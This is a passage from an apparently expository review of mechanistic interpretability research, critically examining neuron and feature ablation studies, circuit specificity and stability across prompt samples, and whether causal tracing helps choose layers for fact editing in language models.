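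But most of the effects are small. Removing a number feature lowered its word's logit by 0.52 on average, but removing an ordinary noun feature, the type that made up about half of the total, lowered it by only 0.06. A drop of 0.06 reduces a word's probability by about 6%. Only 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. "Necessary" in the paper's title therefore means that removing the feature has a detectable effect, not that the model fails without it. The output measure is also narrow. A logit scores the next token, and a single-word feature is typically active on the word itself, so the experiment largely measures how likely the model is to repeat the word.

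Cho and colleagues also read off the model's provisional predictions at the layer of the ablation and checked whether the word kept roughly its previous rank. It did for 96% to 98% of features from LlamaScope, a published family of autoencoders, and for 62% to 71% of features from GemmaScope, another family, in the two Gemma 2 models. They attribute the difference to the autoencoders' training. But the LlamaScope results come from Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, so the difference could come from the language models instead.

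A comparison within Gemma 3 1B avoids this problem because the language model stays the same. The word kept its rank for 91% of GemmaScope features but only 68% of features from BatchTopK, a third kind of autoencoder, so the choice of autoencoder affects how replaceable its features appear. A researcher who finds that a feature matters can't assume that a similar feature from a different autoencoder matters too. Rankings of neurons don't have this particular weakness, because neurons are part of the model.

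### Ablating the same neurons during other tasks

Damage to addition is weak evidence that the removed neurons are specific to addition if removing them would damage everything else too. Li and Subramani therefore calculate a specificity gap, which is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. A gap near zero means that ablating the other tasks' circuits did about as much harm on average.

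| Circuit | Scoring method | Gap with zeros (points) | Gap with averages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Circuits of heads and blocks fail this test almost completely with EAP-IG scores, although their necessity was 0.56 with zeros, slightly higher than for neurons. They fail because the circuits for different tasks contain much the same components. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks, half of all those in the model. Removing so much of a model damages almost anything it does. A necessity test with random controls doesn't reveal this, since removing a block that every task needs will always do more damage than removing a random attention head.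 The controls match the numbers of heads and blocks, but not how much each contributes to the model's general operation.

Neuron circuits hardly overlap between tasks, except for the easy and hard science questions, which come from the same benchmark. But the neurons selected for one task still matter a good deal for the others. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's neurons removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy. Ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on the colour and science questions, which left the model roughly at the level of guessing.

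The circuits' different sizes complicate the comparison. In the same model, with EAP-IG, the circuit for colour questions has 6,874 neurons, while the other five average 1,234, so removing it would probably do more damage even if it weren't specific to those questions. The circuit for hard science questions has only 173 neurons, while the others average 2,574, yet removing it hurt performance on those questions more than removing the larger circuits did. The science result is therefore more convincing than the colour result.

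The experiment supports the claim that these 173 neurons help with this kind of question more than with the others, but it doesn't establish what they contribute. The two prompts in each pair contain the same question with the answer options in a different order, and the scores reflect what changes between them. The neurons may track which letter belongs to the right answer, while the science knowledge needed to recognise that answer is stored elsewhere.

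### From single tasks to cognitive domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested specificity on a much larger scale, with 46 tasks and six open models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

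Researchers ranked the neurons for each task by attribution patching and took the top 0.1%. Then they ran the model on a different task while replacing those neurons' activations with their values on the alternative version of the problem, repeating this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they didn't.

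| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The headline figure depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has the largest drop and supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average drops would be about 19% and 2.4%, a ratio of about eight. The difference is still large, and it appeared in every domain and in all six models.

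This test is fairer than one with random neurons because every task contributes the same number of neurons, and the neurons from other domains are all important for some task. It also goes further than a test on held-out prompts, because the neurons come from one task and the damage appears on another. A researcher who knows which neurons matter for one language task can predict damage to other language tasks. The prediction is much weaker for social reasoning, because most of the accuracy remains.

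Some of the transfer is probably between very similar tasks. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and several of them pose the same kind of problem, some in digits and others in words. Damage that spreads from "132 − 129" to "one hundred thirty-two minus one hundred twenty-nine" is expected, and it is weaker evidence for a general system of formal reasoning than damage that spreads from arithmetic to code. However, Han and colleagues find that mathematics shares more of its top neurons with code than with physical reasoning.

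The replacement values could also exaggerate the separation. Replacing the activations of nearly constant neurons, like those in Yavuz's study of capital cities, with their averages would seem harmless in every domain even if the model relies on those neurons. However, replacing activations with zeros gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to words about people or objects rather than contribute to reasoning. To test this, the researchers repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks. The analysis still separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Their other control is more useful, because GPT-2 differs from the larger models in many other ways. It showed that the overlap between two tasks' neurons contains information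 beyond the similarity of their prompts.

The specificity is sharper here than in the smaller models that Li and Subramani tested, perhaps partly because their lists were longer. In Gemma 2 2B, their circuit for a task averaged about 0.9% of all neurons, nine times the share that Han and colleagues used. When Li and Subramani lengthened the list for each prompt from 10% to 30% of neurons, the gap shrank from 29.4 points to 18.1 with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with relevance patching. Longer lists seem to include more neurons that many tasks need.

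The modularity study is good evidence about function at the level of whole domains. It doesn't show how the neurons work together, or whether two tasks that share a neuron use it for the same purpose. The comparison with the brain is more tentative, since researchers have never tested many of these 46 tasks on people in a scanner. The team assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what each network generally does.

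### Does the same list come back?

If the neurons on a list change from one prompt to the next, it is unclear what the list describes. Li and Subramani test for this by measuring the share of each prompt's own list that belongs to the task's circuit. For heads and blocks, the median share was 89% with EAP-IG and 78% with relevance patching. For neurons, it was 3.9% with EAP-IG and 4.5% with relevance patching.

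These low figures are less alarming than they look. The top 10% of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B is a list of about 23,000, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in a larger model. Most of the 23,000 probably have tiny effects, so their ranks change easily. A reuse of 4% is also far above chance, since practically no neuron would appear on half of a thousand random lists. But neurons recurred much less than heads and blocks at every list length, including the top 1%. A stricter rule, which required a neuron to appear on 85% of the lists, left few neurons and reduced necessity from about 0.5 to between 0.05 and 0.19.

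Results can vary widely between individual prompts but little between large samples of prompts. If a neuron appears on 60% of one set of 1,000 lists, it should appear on about 56% to 64% of another set of 1,000 in roughly 95% of cases, provided the prompts come from the same source. The circuit could therefore be nearly the same in a second sample even if it describes no single prompt well.

Changing the scoring method makes a bigger difference. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Neuron circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching had an average index of 0.16 for the same model and task. Two lists of 1,000 neurons with that overlap have about 276 in common. Yet both methods' circuits had a necessity of about 0.5, so two largely different lists can predict damage almost equally well, which makes it hard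 to treat either one as the only mechanism.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change between samples. They studied edges instead of neurons, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than. They found circuits with EAP-IG and varied the prompts by bootstrapping, generating new datasets and paraphrasing. The bootstrap, their main method, draws as many prompts as the original dataset contains, with replacement. They repeated it 100 times.

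| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index between circuits | Prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.56 means that about 72% of one circuit's edges also appear in the other, and 0.79 means about 88%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, a standard their own circuits fell well short of.

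The bootstrap changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is odd. The researchers suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism stays the same when the prompts change. But a new dataset also has sampling noise, and average scores from two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as those from two fresh samples of the same size. Perhaps the datasets differed in size. The figure for paraphrases also leaves out subject-verb agreement, so it isn't an average over the same tasks.

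For GPT-2 Small, they also measured every edge's effect on each prompt exactly, rather than estimating it from gradients. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With plain edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. They conclude that an edge's causal effect is volatile, not a fixed property of the edge.

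The average can still be reliable with variation of this size. If the standard deviation is half the average, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the average. Ranking edges by their averages and applying a cut-off is less reliable. Two edges with true averages of 1.00 and 0.98, each with a standard error of 0.05, will come out in the wrong order about four times in ten. If the cut-off falls between them, the swap changes which edge is in the circuit but barely changes the explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index counts all edges equally and could miss a stable core of important ones.

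Some of their other comparisons are harder to explain by borderline cases. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, they changed how EAP-IG combines scores over prompts and which values replace the activations. One version produced a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of ten, and the two shared only three edges. Both circuits gave the same answer as the model on about 80% of prompts. The circuits for indirect objects in this model also differed, but none of them matched the model's answer on more than 31% of prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence about circuits that do match it.

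The variance study doesn't rank neurons, and rankings of single neurons may be less repeatable than its results, as in Mishra's comparison of two halves of the data. Repeatability is easy to check when the scores come from gradients. A researcher who saves every neuron's score on every prompt can resample the saved scores thousands of times without running the model again, and report how often each neuron ranks near the top. This would distinguish the neurons that always rank near the top from those that do so only because of the particular sample.

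### Choosing where to edit a fact

People also want rankings for practical uses such as correcting a model's factual errors. If causal effects show where a model stores a fact, they should also show where to edit the model to change that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could already recall correctly.

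They located each fact with causal tracing, which is activation patching with noise added to the subject of the prompt. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability this recovered. They then edited the fact with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of that answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

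Editing at layer 6 was the standard choice because causal tracing gives large effects in the early layers on average. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was −0.13, whereas it should have been positive if tracing showed where to edit. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

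Those percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so within most layers there was almost no variation for the tracing effect to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at layer 28. Their broader experiments are more informative because the success of the edits varied more. These covered four editing methods and several goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the goal was to train the model to give the right answer to a prompt with noise in it, which copies the tracing experiment.

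They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. An edit at one layer can then override what other layers contribute. On this view, causal tracing can correctly identify where a fact is normally stored without helping researchers choose where to intervene. It also means that a successful edit isn't good evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, though researchers had often used edits this way.

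The study covers only whole layers, short factual prompts and models from before 2023, so it doesn't show that rankings of neurons are useless for editing. Predicting the effect of an ablation is also much easier than predicting the effect of an edit. A neuron's score comes from zeroing the neuron, or from a gradient estimate of what zeroing it would do. Zeroing it on new prompts repeats that experiment, whereas an edit writes something new into the weights.

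Later results suggest that the purpose of the intervention matters. Marks and colleagues made a classifier generalise better by removing features they had found through causal effects, although a person had to judge which features were irrelevant. Li and Subramani consider their findings consistent with those of Hase and colleagues, but warn that if many tasks share the same MLP blocks, changing a block's weights to correct one fact may disturb other behaviour. Anyone choosing a layer or group of neurons to edit would do better to try several and compare the edits on paraphrases of the fact, neighbouring facts and unrelated tasks.
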